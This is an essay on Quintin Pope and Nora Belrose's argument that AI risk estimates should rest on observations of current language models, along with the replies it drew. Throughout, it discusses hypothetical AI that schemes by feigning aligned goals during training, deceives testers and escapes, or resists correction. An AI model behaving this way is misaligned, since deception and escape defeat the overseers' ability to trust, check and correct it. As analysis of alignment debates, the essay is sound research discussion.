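# Pope and Belrose's case for judging AI risk by current language models

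## What Pope and Belrose ask people to do

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are machine-learning researchers who criticised the way people estimate the danger from advanced AI in a series of essays from 2023 and 2024. Much of the worry that AI could kill or disempower humanity rests on arguments that writers worked out before anyone had built a generally capable AI system. Pope and Belrose hold that early systems of that sort now exist and that researchers can study them. They want people to base estimates of the risk on what those studies find, and to drop any older argument that conflicts with the findings. They also think the risk is low, but a reader could reject that claim and still accept their advice about method.

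Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University when the first essays appeared. In September 2023 he won the $50,000 first prize in an AI essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to the university's *The conscience of AI*. Belrose led interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, at EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open language models.

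### Language models and the older theory

Pope and Belrose mainly have in mind large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers start with random weights and a huge collection of text, mostly written by people. They feed in a stretch of text, and the network outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Its score depends on how much probability it gave to the one that actually came next. An algorithm then computes, for all the weights at once, the direction of change that would improve the score fastest. The training program moves every weight a small step in that direction and repeats the process with new text. This procedure is called gradient descent. After enough rounds, the network can continue almost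 any text plausibly.

Such a network is still a poor assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. So developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then adjust the LLM's weights so that it produces answers the second network scores highly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, went through both stages. It was the strongest public model when Pope and Belrose began to write.

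The older theory took shape before there were any such systems to study. Its best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), his colleague Nate Soares, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. They argued that a very capable AI will pursue some goal, and that its intelligence doesn't limit what that goal can be. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the AI off, so an AI with the wrong goal would tend to seek control. They also argued that human values are so complex that a small error in copying them could be disastrous once a powerful system acts on the copy. In their view, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, because an AI that understood its situation would behave well until it no longer had to. This last claim matters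 for everything Pope and Belrose propose, because anyone who accepts it has a reason to discount reassuring observations in advance.

### The essays and their estimates

In March 2023, Pope (2023) published the first essay, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a segment-by-segment response to a *Bankless* podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope thought optimists too rarely engaged with the pessimists' specific arguments. He put his own estimate of "doom" at around 5%.

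In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, published that September, Belrose (2023) opposed a moratorium on AI research, partly because it would deny researchers the stronger models they need to learn from. The essay also introduced the "white box" argument, which relies on developers' ability to compute directly on a network's weights.

Pope and Belrose made that argument the centre of their essay *AI is easy to control*, which they published in late 2023 with a new website, AI Optimists. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects the most powerful future AI to resemble the brain more than an LLM, published a long reply on 1 December, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Byrnes (2023) reports that Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% and call it "a tail risk worth considering".

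In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024), Belrose and Pope argued against the fear that training will produce schemers, AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims so that they can pursue different ones later. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

These figures estimate different things, so they don't show that Pope or Belrose grew five or fifty times more confident within a year. The 5% is Pope's alone and is for "doom", which he doesn't define. The 1% is a joint estimate of extinction, and the 0.1% covers only one route to catastrophe.

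Others have since made the same complaint about method. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relied on "vague theoretical arguments" and parables where a reader would expect evidence.

### The norm in three claims

Pope and Belrose rely on their norm more often than they state it. The following version is a reconstruction from several essays:

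1. The observed behaviour of trained neural networks is evidence about the AI that people will build later.
2. This evidence outweighs theory that nobody has tested.
3. People who held the older theory should by now have changed their estimates.

Pope argues most explicitly for the relevance of present networks in a passage about intuitions. He writes that much of one's sense of how hard alignment research is "should come from observations about the hardness of general ML research". (Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims match those of its developers or users.) His reason is that the two are clearly related and ordinary machine learning offers far more examples to learn from. If someone misjudges ordinary machine learning, he argues, there is little reason to trust their judgement about alignment. For example, Yudkowsky had assumed in a discussion of alignment that generative adversarial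 networks, a method for training image generators, did not work on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says that they did, in under a day. One anecdote cannot show that a person's judgement is generally poor, and the quoted sentence is about the difficulty of research, a narrower subject than the behaviour of future AI. But Byrnes, an opponent, reads Pope and Belrose as making the broader claim too, because throughout their joint essay they treat properties of current LLMs as direct evidence about powerful future AI.

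Belrose ranks observation above theory most plainly in her account of the field's history. Before GPT-3 arrived in 2020, she writes, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they spent their time on theory, philosophical debate and toy experiments. She judges that this work did very little good and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She expects the same to happen under a pause, with false speculations "entrenched as orthodoxy without empirical evidence to falsify them". Part of her evidence is that MIRI has admitted its own research failed. This supports her case less than she suggests, because MIRI's research would also be likely to fail if the problem were as hard as MIRI had always maintained. Her better point is that a mistaken theorist with no system to examine can stay mistaken for decades, because nothing in the work itself will reveal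 the error.

Pope and Belrose mostly imply, rather than state, that pessimists should already have revised their views. Pope comes closest to saying so when he disputes Yudkowsky's rocket analogy. Yudkowsky had said on the podcast that he must be wrong about something, but that a first-time rocket builder's mistakes do not usually make the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope replied that in this analogy Yudkowsky is the outside commentator who calls the rocket doomed and lists reasons, not the engineer. If such a commentator proves wrong about how rockets work, the odds of a successful flight should go up. More generally, Pope argues that if all your arguments point towards some conclusion X, "discovering that you’re wrong about something should, in expectation, reduce your confidence in X". He concedes that the transcript can also be read as Yudkowsky talking about the optimists'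 mistakes, in which case Yudkowsky would have been right.

Pope also describes the only position from which finding an error could make a pessimist more pessimistic. Suppose someone put the chance of survival at one in a million before considering any specific argument, and the arguments then raised that estimate to one in ten thousand. Finding a flaw in those arguments would lower the estimate again. Pope says Yudkowsky does not talk like someone in that position.

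### How far an observation should move an estimate

Probability theory has an exact rule for the movement Pope describes, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 90% is 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio of an observation is the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Then:

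new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If someone gives a hypothesis a 50% chance and then observes something twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, their odds rise to 2 to 1, or about 67%. An observation that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change their estimate, however striking it is.

The rule also shows how much evidence Pope's opponents would have to accept to reach his estimate. Moving from a 90% chance of doom (odds of 9 to 1) to his 5% (1 to 19) takes evidence that favours the hopeful side by 171 to 1 in total. Ten independent observations would be enough if each were 1.7 times as probable in a world where AI turns out safe as in one where it doesn't. But ten reports that ten similar chatbots are polite aren't independent, and together they count for little more than one.

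Good news and bad news are tied together in this arithmetic. Before looking, a person can work out where each possible observation would leave the estimate. The average of those results, weighted by how probable each observation is, must equal the estimate the person holds already:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Here H is the hypothesis and E the observation. If seeing E would raise the estimate of H, failing to see E must lower it, because the average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the current one. A person who would have taken bad behaviour in LLMs as confirmation but treats good behaviour as irrelevant breaks this rule.

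On LessWrong, the forum where much of the dispute took place, a defender of the norm applied this to the fragility of human values. An older claim holds that specifying human goals to a machine so that it does what people want is laborious and fragile. An obvious consequence, though not a certain one, would be that developers find it intractably hard to get GPT-4 to help people with things. If that had happened, everyone would have counted it in favour of the claim. Since it did not happen, the defender argued, people have to count its absence against the claim.

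As an invented example, suppose that a person gives H a probability of 60%, and that intractable trouble with GPT-4 had a 50% chance if H is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Trouble would have raised the person's estimate to 88%, and its absence lowers it to 45%. If the two chances were instead 5% and 1%, trouble would still have raised the estimate to 88%, because the ratio is still 5 to 1, but its absence would lower it only to 59%.

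Both calculations obey the rule, and most of the disagreement is about the difference between them. The balance of expected evidence determines the direction of the change, but its size depends on how strongly the older theory implied trouble in a model like GPT-4. Many who hold the theory say it hardly did, because they expected AI to look fine until it became capable enough to be dangerous. If they expected that, and the optimists expected good behaviour too, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and neither side has much reason to revise its view. The optimists respond that a theory compatible with any behaviour before the catastrophe spreads its probability thinly, so it must become less likely relative to a rival that put more probability on what happened. That is correct, but it doesn't apply to a pessimist who did predict a helpful GPT-4. Few people on either side wrote their predictions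 down beforehand.

The success of RLHF makes the same issue harder to dismiss. Hardly anyone thinks the method will work at every level of capability, or knows where it will fail. Each time it works on a stronger model, it rules out some of the levels at which it might have failed. Anyone who thought failure at those levels was a real possibility must now give more probability to failure at higher levels, or to no failure at all. Only someone who already expected the method to fail beyond present models can keep their view unchanged. Some pessimists say that they did, and that they expect it to fail in systems that act on their own for long periods and understand their own situation well.

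### What the norm leaves out

This norm for responding to evidence does not imply that AI is safe. If models began to deceive their developers without prompting, it would require Pope and Belrose to raise their estimates of the risk. Belrose attributes almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to sudden jumps in capability, which would leave people too little time to notice and correct a fault, so signs of such jumps ought to worry her. A person can also accept everything the pair believe about the technical problem and remain a pessimist. Byrnes, for example, would still expect a catastrophe even if an easy method of control existed, because some people would not use it.

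The norm leaves room for theory as long as observations can count against it, and Pope and Belrose use a good deal of theory themselves. Pope's optimism draws on shard theory, an account of how values form in people and how a similar process might be guided in AI. He thinks human values arise through fairly simple learning, on principles close to those of current neural networks, and he would rather look at how children are raised than at how humans evolved. This is a theoretical argument with humans as its main evidence. Belrose and Pope also use philosophical arguments against the case for scheming. These concern when possibilities can be treated as equally likely and whether an AI has goals over and above its behaviour. They recommend their own view of goals because it turns questions about goals into questions about "behaviors observable in the training data", but they admit that it does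 not yet settle which patterns of behaviour will prevail in unfamiliar situations.

Even then, somebody has to interpret the observations, and Pope gives an example in which this went badly. The researcher John Wentworth had suggested that a search process such as gradient descent might produce self-reinforcing patterns that exploit its flaws and take it over. Another forum user constructed a case with 16 adjustable dimensions in which this happened. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini raised the number to 1,000, still tiny compared with a real network, and got a very different result, which weakly suggested that the danger shrinks as networks grow. People drew different conclusions from this result, and Pope calls such outcomes very typical of alignment research. If he is right, many experiments in the field provide only weak evidence, with likelihood ratios closer to 1 than either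 side would like, and a person needs a theory of how networks learn even to say which side a result supports.

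## Why they distrust the older theory

Pope and Belrose want observations of real networks to outweigh the older theory. Because a good theory can deserve more trust than a few new observations, they have to show what is wrong with this one. They start with the track record of people who made confident predictions about neural networks.

### Experts who misjudged neural networks

Yudkowsky said on the podcast that optimists about alignment had not yet met the real problems, and that reality would turn them into "grizzled old cynics" who understand why things are hard. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope answers with a case in which the cynics were wrong. Classical statistical learning theory, which studies when a program can generalise from examples, led most experts to distrust networks with more adjustable numbers than training examples. Such a network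 has enough freedom to memorise every example exactly, so they expected it to do that and fail on anything new. Researchers built these networks anyway, and the networks generalised. According to Pope, the theorists readily explained why deep learning couldn't work, and began to revise their assumptions only after it worked.

He puts Yudkowsky in the same camp. Yudkowsky had once mocked the idea that a neural network would think because the brain is also massively parallel. He wrote that one might as well build a computer in the form of a little person and hope for it to walk. Read strictly, his point is that two things that share one property need not share another, which is still sound. But he wrongly predicted that someone who builds such a network will find that "nothing happens".

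His mistake about GANs has more to do with alignment. He was arguing with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose plan involved stacking AI systems recursively. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get this right on the first try with six months of extra work. He wrote that if they could, GANs would have worked on the first try too, and in fact they did. Yudkowsky had treated the supposed trouble with GANs as a sign of how often things go wrong in machine learning, so by the odds rule, anyone who found that persuasive should now move some way towards Christiano's view. Christiano's plan could still fail, since an image generator may be easy to build even if recursive stacks are hard.

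These errors don't all count equally against Yudkowsky's views on alignment. The learning theorists' error and the one in the passage about parallel networks were both underestimates of what networks could do. People who made that mistake have no special authority on what goals capable networks will have, but their mistake doesn't make the networks safer. The GAN error counts for more because Yudkowsky's pessimism depends heavily on his sense of how often new engineering fails at the first attempt.

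### Evolution and ice cream

Yudkowsky's warning about analogies also applies to one of his own favourites, the comparison between evolution and AI training. Evolution selected our ancestors for one result, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives passed on. But people don't pursue that result; they eat ice cream and use contraceptives. Gradient descent also improves a system in small steps according to a score, so Yudkowsky argues that a network trained this way will probably come to pursue things that merely accompanied a good score in training, and may later do so at the score's expense. The argument is number 16 in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect disaster, also known as the "List of Lethalities".

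Pope accepts the facts about people and rejects the comparison with gradient descent. He divides every existing learning process into three levels:

| What the level does | In people | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connectome, the pattern of connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of the neurons | Activations, the numbers the network computes for a given input |

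Evolution works on the top level. It can change the genome, and so the brain's reward circuits, but it can't pass on what one generation has learned. Gradient descent works directly on the middle level. Barnett and colleagues later made the same point by comparing evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. Nobody would be surprised if the final network had quirks that were hard to predict from the outer algorithm's score.

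In Pope's account of the taste for ice cream, ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt tended to have more descendants, so evolution favoured reward circuits that respond to those foods. When someone today eats ice cream, the circuits fire and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out again. Sellers profit from strong preferences, so they make foods that trigger the circuits strongly.

In Yudkowsky's version, evolution trained humans to want gazelle and honey, and they then behaved differently in a new environment. Pope sees two separate training runs. Ancestral brains learned in a world that rewarded eating gazelle, and modern brains started afresh in a world that rewards eating ice cream. People fear that an AI will change its behaviour when it leaves its training environment, but no single learner did that in this case. Pope concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad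 actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because developers often use a learned reward function whose exact form they don't know.

He also points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could never favour reward circuits that made people value it. An AI will presumably have a concept of human values while its developers are still training it.

Soares replied that squirrels don't invent birth control, but we can infer little from this about what smarter squirrels would do. A squirrel may act as if it cared about having descendants only because it has no way to enjoy sex without them, and a model may likewise behave well only because it has few alternatives. Pope answered that the causes differ. In his account, people use birth control because they learned from scratch in a new environment, with reward circuits that were never aimed at fitness, and nothing in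 that process corresponds to giving a trained network more options.

Pope's answer weakens evolution as evidence about training. It does less to weaken Soares's more general point that what an agent does with few options is a poor guide to what it would do with many, because that point doesn't depend on comparing training with evolution. Pope's distinction between one training run and two also assumes that training ends before people use the system. If an AI kept learning from its users, new rewards could give it new wants, much as ice cream did for people. Pope argues elsewhere in the essay that developers could build such systems if they chose to.

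Barnett and colleagues prefer to compare gradient descent with upbringing. They say you can reliably predict that someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will condemn it too. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply, a writer who signs as S.K. objects that this fails at least for extramarital sex, because people brought up to condemn it sometimes have it anyway. The objection is fair, because people worry less about the values an AI will profess than about how it will act when it has something to gain.

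### Rockets, computer security and the missing attacker

Yudkowsky also compares alignment with computer security and rocketry. Security experts learn to assume that a system has a flaw and that an attacker will find it. A misaligned AI smarter than its makers would be a formidable attacker, so an alignment method would have to be almost flawless. It would also have to work the first time it really mattered, as a rocket must at launch.

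Pope replies that machine learning doesn't behave like either field. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, but nobody can swap a computer's hard drive with its processor. They can record how a network's weights change when it learns a task, then add that change to another copy to give it the skill, or subtract it to remove the skill. They can also join parts of different networks without retraining. Larger networks learn faster and are more robust, and doubling a network's size usually does no harm, whereas doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks at random would make it explode.

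Yudkowsky remarks that a mistaken rocket builder rarely finds the rocket flying higher than planned. This is plausible for a machine in which hundreds of parts must all work, since most surprises there are bad. Pope's examples help answer the remark because they suggest that networks tolerate far more disruption, though they mainly concern performance. A network that still writes good English after someone swaps two of its layers has robust skills, but this is weaker evidence about its aims.

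His other objection is that alignment normally has no attacker. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt. Gradient descent won't adapt to defeat a training method, so Pope regards one that gives an AI good values 99% of the time as very close to a full solution. Users do try to trick chatbots into misbehaving, but ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards its own weak points. People can be manipulated too, and Pope thinks immunity matters less than whether a person or an AI tries to avoid situations that would corrupt its values.

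Pope concedes that a bad enough failure would create an attacker, the misaligned AI itself. How reassuring a 99% success rate is therefore depends on how much harm one failure would do. If ten developers each used the method once and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10%, and with a hundred developers it would be 63%. Pope expects that developers could get close to 100% by training several models and having them check one another. This would work less well if the models all failed in the same way.

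Yudkowsky also said that people learn security by breaking things. Pope answers that people in alignment don't agree on when something has broken, as they do in security. One disputed case is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train AI to value human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with "tiny molecular smiley-faces". Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky refuted it. The objection assumes that a trained agent seeks to maximise its reward, whereas Pope thinks reward mostly reinforces whatever thinking led up to it.

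Yudkowsky replied in the comments under the essay. He called it "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. He also found it odd that Pope had criticized an unrehearsed podcast for a lay audience, and suggested that a critic pick an item from the "List of Lethalities". Pope replied that he had already written a post about item 16 on that list. He chose as his strongest point his criticism of Yudkowsky's remark that current AI does not get smarter "as you run it". Yudkowsky had made the remark while using the rapid progress of Go programs to argue that AI could overtake people suddenly.

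Pope first aimed his strongest point at a claim Yudkowsky wasn't making. He took Yudkowsky's remark to be about training, during which models plainly do improve. Yudkowsky complained that Pope had completely misunderstood him, and that he had meant GPT-4 does not get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope added the correction to his essay and argued that this claim fails too. DeepMind could have programmed its Go player AlphaGo Zero to learn after every move instead of after whole games. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 continuously on its conversations, at more expense and with the risk that users would feed it harmful data. Researchers have built systems that learn as they run, but these do not learn from dramatically less data. Pope concludes that there is no single missing ingredient that would set off a sudden jump.

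### Counting possible goals

Pope and Belrose attacked an argument that Joe Carlsmith set out in his report *Scheming AIs*. According to this argument, an honest model needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because whatever it wants, it can score well by pretending. More of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

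In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope use the same reasoning to reach the false conclusion that training should produce a network that overfits, or memorises its training examples. A network that generalises must give the right answers on new examples, while an overfitted one may give any answers, so more of the possible networks overfit.

Pope and Belrose work this out for a real network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The number of these that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. The fraction of those that also get over half of the new problems right was too small for their software to calculate. Yet the trained network did generalise. An inability to overfit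 doesn't explain this, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were usually close to those of networks that generalised well.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you pick the two end points at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line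 through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. In the comments, the post's author adds that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs all the time. Unlike Belrose and Pope, this writer still thinks that counting provides some evidence, and less of it the further the count is from how training works.

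In reply to a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, Carlsmith said he puts more weight on a looser version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming while scoring well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some account of why training would avoid them. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope answer that one could have said the same about overfitting. But the looser version only supplies a starting estimate, which extensive evidence later replaced in the case of overfitting. For scheming, the corresponding evidence would have to come from models that are able to scheme. Refuting an argument for scheming also does not by itself lower the probability of scheming to 0.1%.

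Other critics think Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours correspond to more settings than complicated ones. Someone who counts settings should therefore expect networks to learn simple patterns, which often generalise. Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth both defended corrected counts like this in the comments. It is harder to say whether such a count favours scheming. One commenter argued that "pursue whatever goal happens to be stored here" is a shorter specification than any description of helpfulness. Belrose and Pope point out that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. The commenter granted that deception takes extra computation, but said that anyone discussing powerful AI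 has already assumed it can plan and deceive.

Another objection is that networks avoid overfitting because people worked hard to make them avoid it. For example, Belrose and Pope themselves write that wider networks never generalise worse than narrow ones, but add in a footnote that this holds when researchers adjust the starting weights and the size of the training steps to suit the width. A commenter raised another case, in which an AI player learned to run to the right-hand end of a video-game level because the coin it was meant to collect was always there. Its developers fixed this by moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games. The fix was small, which supports the optimists, but the developers first had to notice the fault, and a schemer would try to prevent that.

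### Whether anything could refute the theory

By late 2025 the critics had turned from particular arguments to the way Yudkowsky and Soares defend them. Barnett and colleagues say that the two did not foresee language models that would be so easy to make friendly, and have since maintained that their theory was always compatible with such models. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligent AI "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work is plotting to poison everyone. This is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

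S.K. replies that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, the absence of attempts is weak evidence. Pope and Belrose's colleague, by contrast, could poison the cookies today. S.K. also says the book offers evidence about existing minds, since it describes how animals and people pursue stand-ins, such as tasty food, for what evolution selected.

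Even if the theory is mainly about the eventual outcome, it should also imply something about the years before it. A commenter under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* compares it with climate science. A climate forecast for 2100 won't tell you tomorrow's weather, but it would be suspicious if it implied nothing about 2040 or 2070. Yudkowsky has made at least one dated forecast. In September 2022 he bet that by the end of 2026 researchers would not have found a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. His trades lowered the market's probability of such a discovery to 25%.

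The LessWrong user lc, who is not an alignment researcher, went through the "List of Lethalities" in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, published that April, and tested its claims on current models wherever they seemed to apply. lc still agrees with most of the list, including the claim that an arbitrarily powerful AI with the wrong aims would kill everyone. The verdicts are harsher where the list has implications for systems that people can now examine:

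- Item 4 holds that the world can't simply decide not to build such an AI. lc thinks this is probably wrong, because training the best models takes enormous resources and governments could stop it for more than two years if they were serious. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had said restraint would delay the danger without removing it.
- Item 8 holds that skills people want from an AI bring unwanted skills with them, as learning to drive red cars also teaches one to drive blue cars. lc judges this wrong in the way that matters, since companies spend billions on training for particular tasks and models improve fastest at those.
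- Item 12 holds that a much more intelligent system works under very different conditions from a weaker one. lc calls this true but misleading, because developers only have to manage the step from one model to the next.
- Item 30 holds that people couldn't check the actions of an AI that outdid them. lc rejects this too. Models were already far better than lc at finding security flaws, yet lc could understand nearly everything they did if they explained it.

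lc was torn about Yudkowsky's claim that AI will resist correction. The mathematical reasons seemed sound, but the agents of April 2026 accepted new instructions halfway through a task. That observation covers ordinary use of those agents, and new models could overturn it. Overall, lc found that phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" did most of the work in Yudkowsky's arguments, and that Christiano had predicted the following four years better. Christiano had expected AI to learn from many short tasks and to advance science by working closely with people.

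Commenters challenged several of the verdicts. One thought Christiano's lead over Yudkowsky was real but modest. On item 8, Habryka replied that companies can push a model only slightly ahead in one field before they have to improve it in all of them, and that models trained as software engineers also become good lawyers. Another commenter questioned lc's confidence in small steps, arguing that danger need not grow in proportion to ability. A series of models could pass every safety test until one that was only slightly more capable deceived its testers and escaped.

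## Whether evidence from language models carries over to stronger AI

Even if the older theory is as weak as its critics say, that doesn't show that future AI will behave like today's language models. Pope and Belrose address this in *AI is easy to control*, arguing that developers have much better tools for shaping an AI than anyone has for shaping a person, and that these tools will keep working when AI surpasses human ability.

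Pope and Belrose begin by comparing AI training to raising children, in a passage that Byrnes reproduces in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Parents can't edit the connections in a child's brain. They set an example, reward and punish, and sometimes the child does the opposite just to be rebellious. Yet most people turn out reasonably kind and absorb the values of their culture. By contrast, AI developers can read and change every weight, choose everything the AI sees, and reset its memory to repeat an experiment. Pope and Belrose reason that if crude methods work fairly well on children, much more precise ones should work better on AI.

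### White-box optimisation

Pope and Belrose call an AI a white box and a brain a black box. The difference matters most in training. Suppose a developer wants to reduce a network's error, L, which depends on its weights, w. If the network were a black box, the developer could only change something, see whether the error fell, and keep the change if it did. With access to the weights, the developer can use gradient descent instead. Written as a formula, each step is:

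new w = old w − step size × gradient of L at old w

The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent is the standard form of white-box optimisation, and its advantage over trial and error grows with the size of the network. In a network with n weights, a small random step typically changes the error by only about 1/√n as much as an equally long step along the gradient, and half of all random steps increase it. With a billion weights, the fraction is about 1 in 32,000.

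Soares took the argument to be about understanding how networks work. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, which he posted in December 2023 after skimming the essay, he objected that there is a "huge gap between having the weights and understanding what’s going on in there". He also worried that people who came to understand networks would probably learn how to make them more capable before they learned how to align them. Pope answered in the comments that the argument had almost nothing to do with understanding, because white-box optimisation gives better control even to someone who has no idea how the network works inside.

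Pope is right about this, because people can apply the formula without knowing what any particular weight does. Byrnes was tired of arguing about the two terms and thought everyone could agree on the facts behind them. It might take decades to explain why an LLM wrote "apple" and not "banana". But anyone who trains an LLM can inspect all its weights and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. Byrnes didn't think either fact was enough to make someone optimistic or pessimistic.

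Gradient descent lowers only the error that the developer has chosen to measure, so it can't distinguish a sincere model from a schemer that scores equally well. Pope and Belrose reply that a secret plan to kill people would use circuitry that could otherwise improve the network's performance, so gradient descent would remove it. This is plausible for a plan that isn't used during training, but less convincing for a schemer, because the plan is its reason for performing well.

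Pope's correction doesn't address another of Soares's objections, that the first theories in a science often fail outside the conditions in which people tested them. Newtonian mechanics passed many tests before it turned out to be wrong at high energies. A first theory of how AI thinks, built from experiments on present models, would have to hold for an AI that is much smarter and has real opportunities to escape human control. Scientists can usually learn from a theory's failure and try again, but Soares thinks the failure of this theory would kill them.

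### Byrnes's challenge

According to Byrnes, Pope and Belrose's essay depends on an unstated assumption that developers will train the most powerful AI much as they train LLMs now. If the assumption is right, he finds many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible, along with some pessimistic ones. If it is wrong, he considers the evidence from LLMs worthless.

Byrnes expects them to be wrong. The brain-like AI he has in mind would plan with a model of the world and learn from reward which thoughts and actions are worthwhile. It would also keep changing its own weights as it ran, which the LLMs he was writing about don't do while they answer a question. A scientist's brain does change in this way when she thinks about a hard problem for ten minutes, and what she learns in the first five minutes is essential to the next five.

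Several of the essay's claims look weaker when applied to such an AI. Pope and Belrose say that developers fully control what an AI sees, but a person lying in bed can work out something important about string theory with no new input. They also say that developers can repeat experiments exactly, but a brain-like AI would have changed after reading the morning paper, so earlier results might no longer hold. They claim that gradient descent dismantles secret plans, but people can have a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. Byrnes tentatively suggests that this is because brains adjust desires by comparing expected reward with actual reward, which is a much cruder method than gradient descent.

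Belrose replied in the comments under Byrnes's post, speaking only for herself. She denied that the argument requires future AI to be anything like an LLM. It requires only that developers align the AI with some kind of white-box optimisation, which she thinks they could also do with a brain-like AI. To address the problem of repeating experiments, she suggested letting the AI learn during the tests and seeing what happens in different environments. She granted that learning on the job is less stable, but argued that the instability should damage an AI's abilities as well as its alignment. In her view, a pessimist would have to explain why alignment should suffer much more, and why nobody would notice during testing. The point about secret desires puzzled her, since she saw no reason to expect the human reward system to overwrite all of them.

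Her reply successfully defends part of the case. If future AI is a neural network, developers will probably be able to compute gradients for it, a tool that parents lack. But Pope and Belrose also rely on LLMs having turned out to be helpful and easy to steer. This evidence comes from systems trained mostly to predict human text, and it would be much weaker evidence about a system that learned mainly from rewards, even if developers used gradient descent on both.

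Pope and Belrose extend their case to AI far beyond present models by arguing that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, so the process can apparently continue indefinitely. Sam Marks, who was very optimistic about LLMs not much smarter than the smartest people, guessed that this claim was his biggest disagreement with the pair. He wanted an argument for it beyond a feeling that gradual improvement should work. Another commenter said the process would work if each generation really shared the aims of the one before, but developers might only manage to prevent disasters by monitoring each generation closely. Every AI smarter than people could then be pretending to share those aims, and the AIs could turn on people as soon as their work became too difficult for anyone to check.

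### Why LLMs behave well

In a later post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that a part of the brain's reward system, which he calls Approval Reward, stops people from pursuing their goals ruthlessly. It makes us feel good when someone we are dealing with is pleased with us, and it also works when we imagine what a friend or hero would think. He thinks this is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. LLMs learn largely by imitating people, so they show some of the same behaviour.

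An AI built mainly on reinforcement learning would have no such reward unless programmers built it in, and Byrnes says they don't yet know how to do that. He imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He thinks the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules, which would give it a motive to deceive them whenever hiding a violation was easier than obeying.

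In his 2023 reply, Byrnes also disputed the comparison with children. The claim that parents use crude tools to shape children into kind adults sounded to him almost as absurd as the claim that parents shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. He thinks children grow up kind mostly because of drives that evolution gave them. If he is right, the success of crude methods on children is weak evidence of how well better methods would work on a mind without those drives. In his view, RLHF doesn't supply them, because it captures what adults prefer, and adult preferences differ from innate drives, much as an adult's sense of humour differs greatly from the innate reactions behind laughter.

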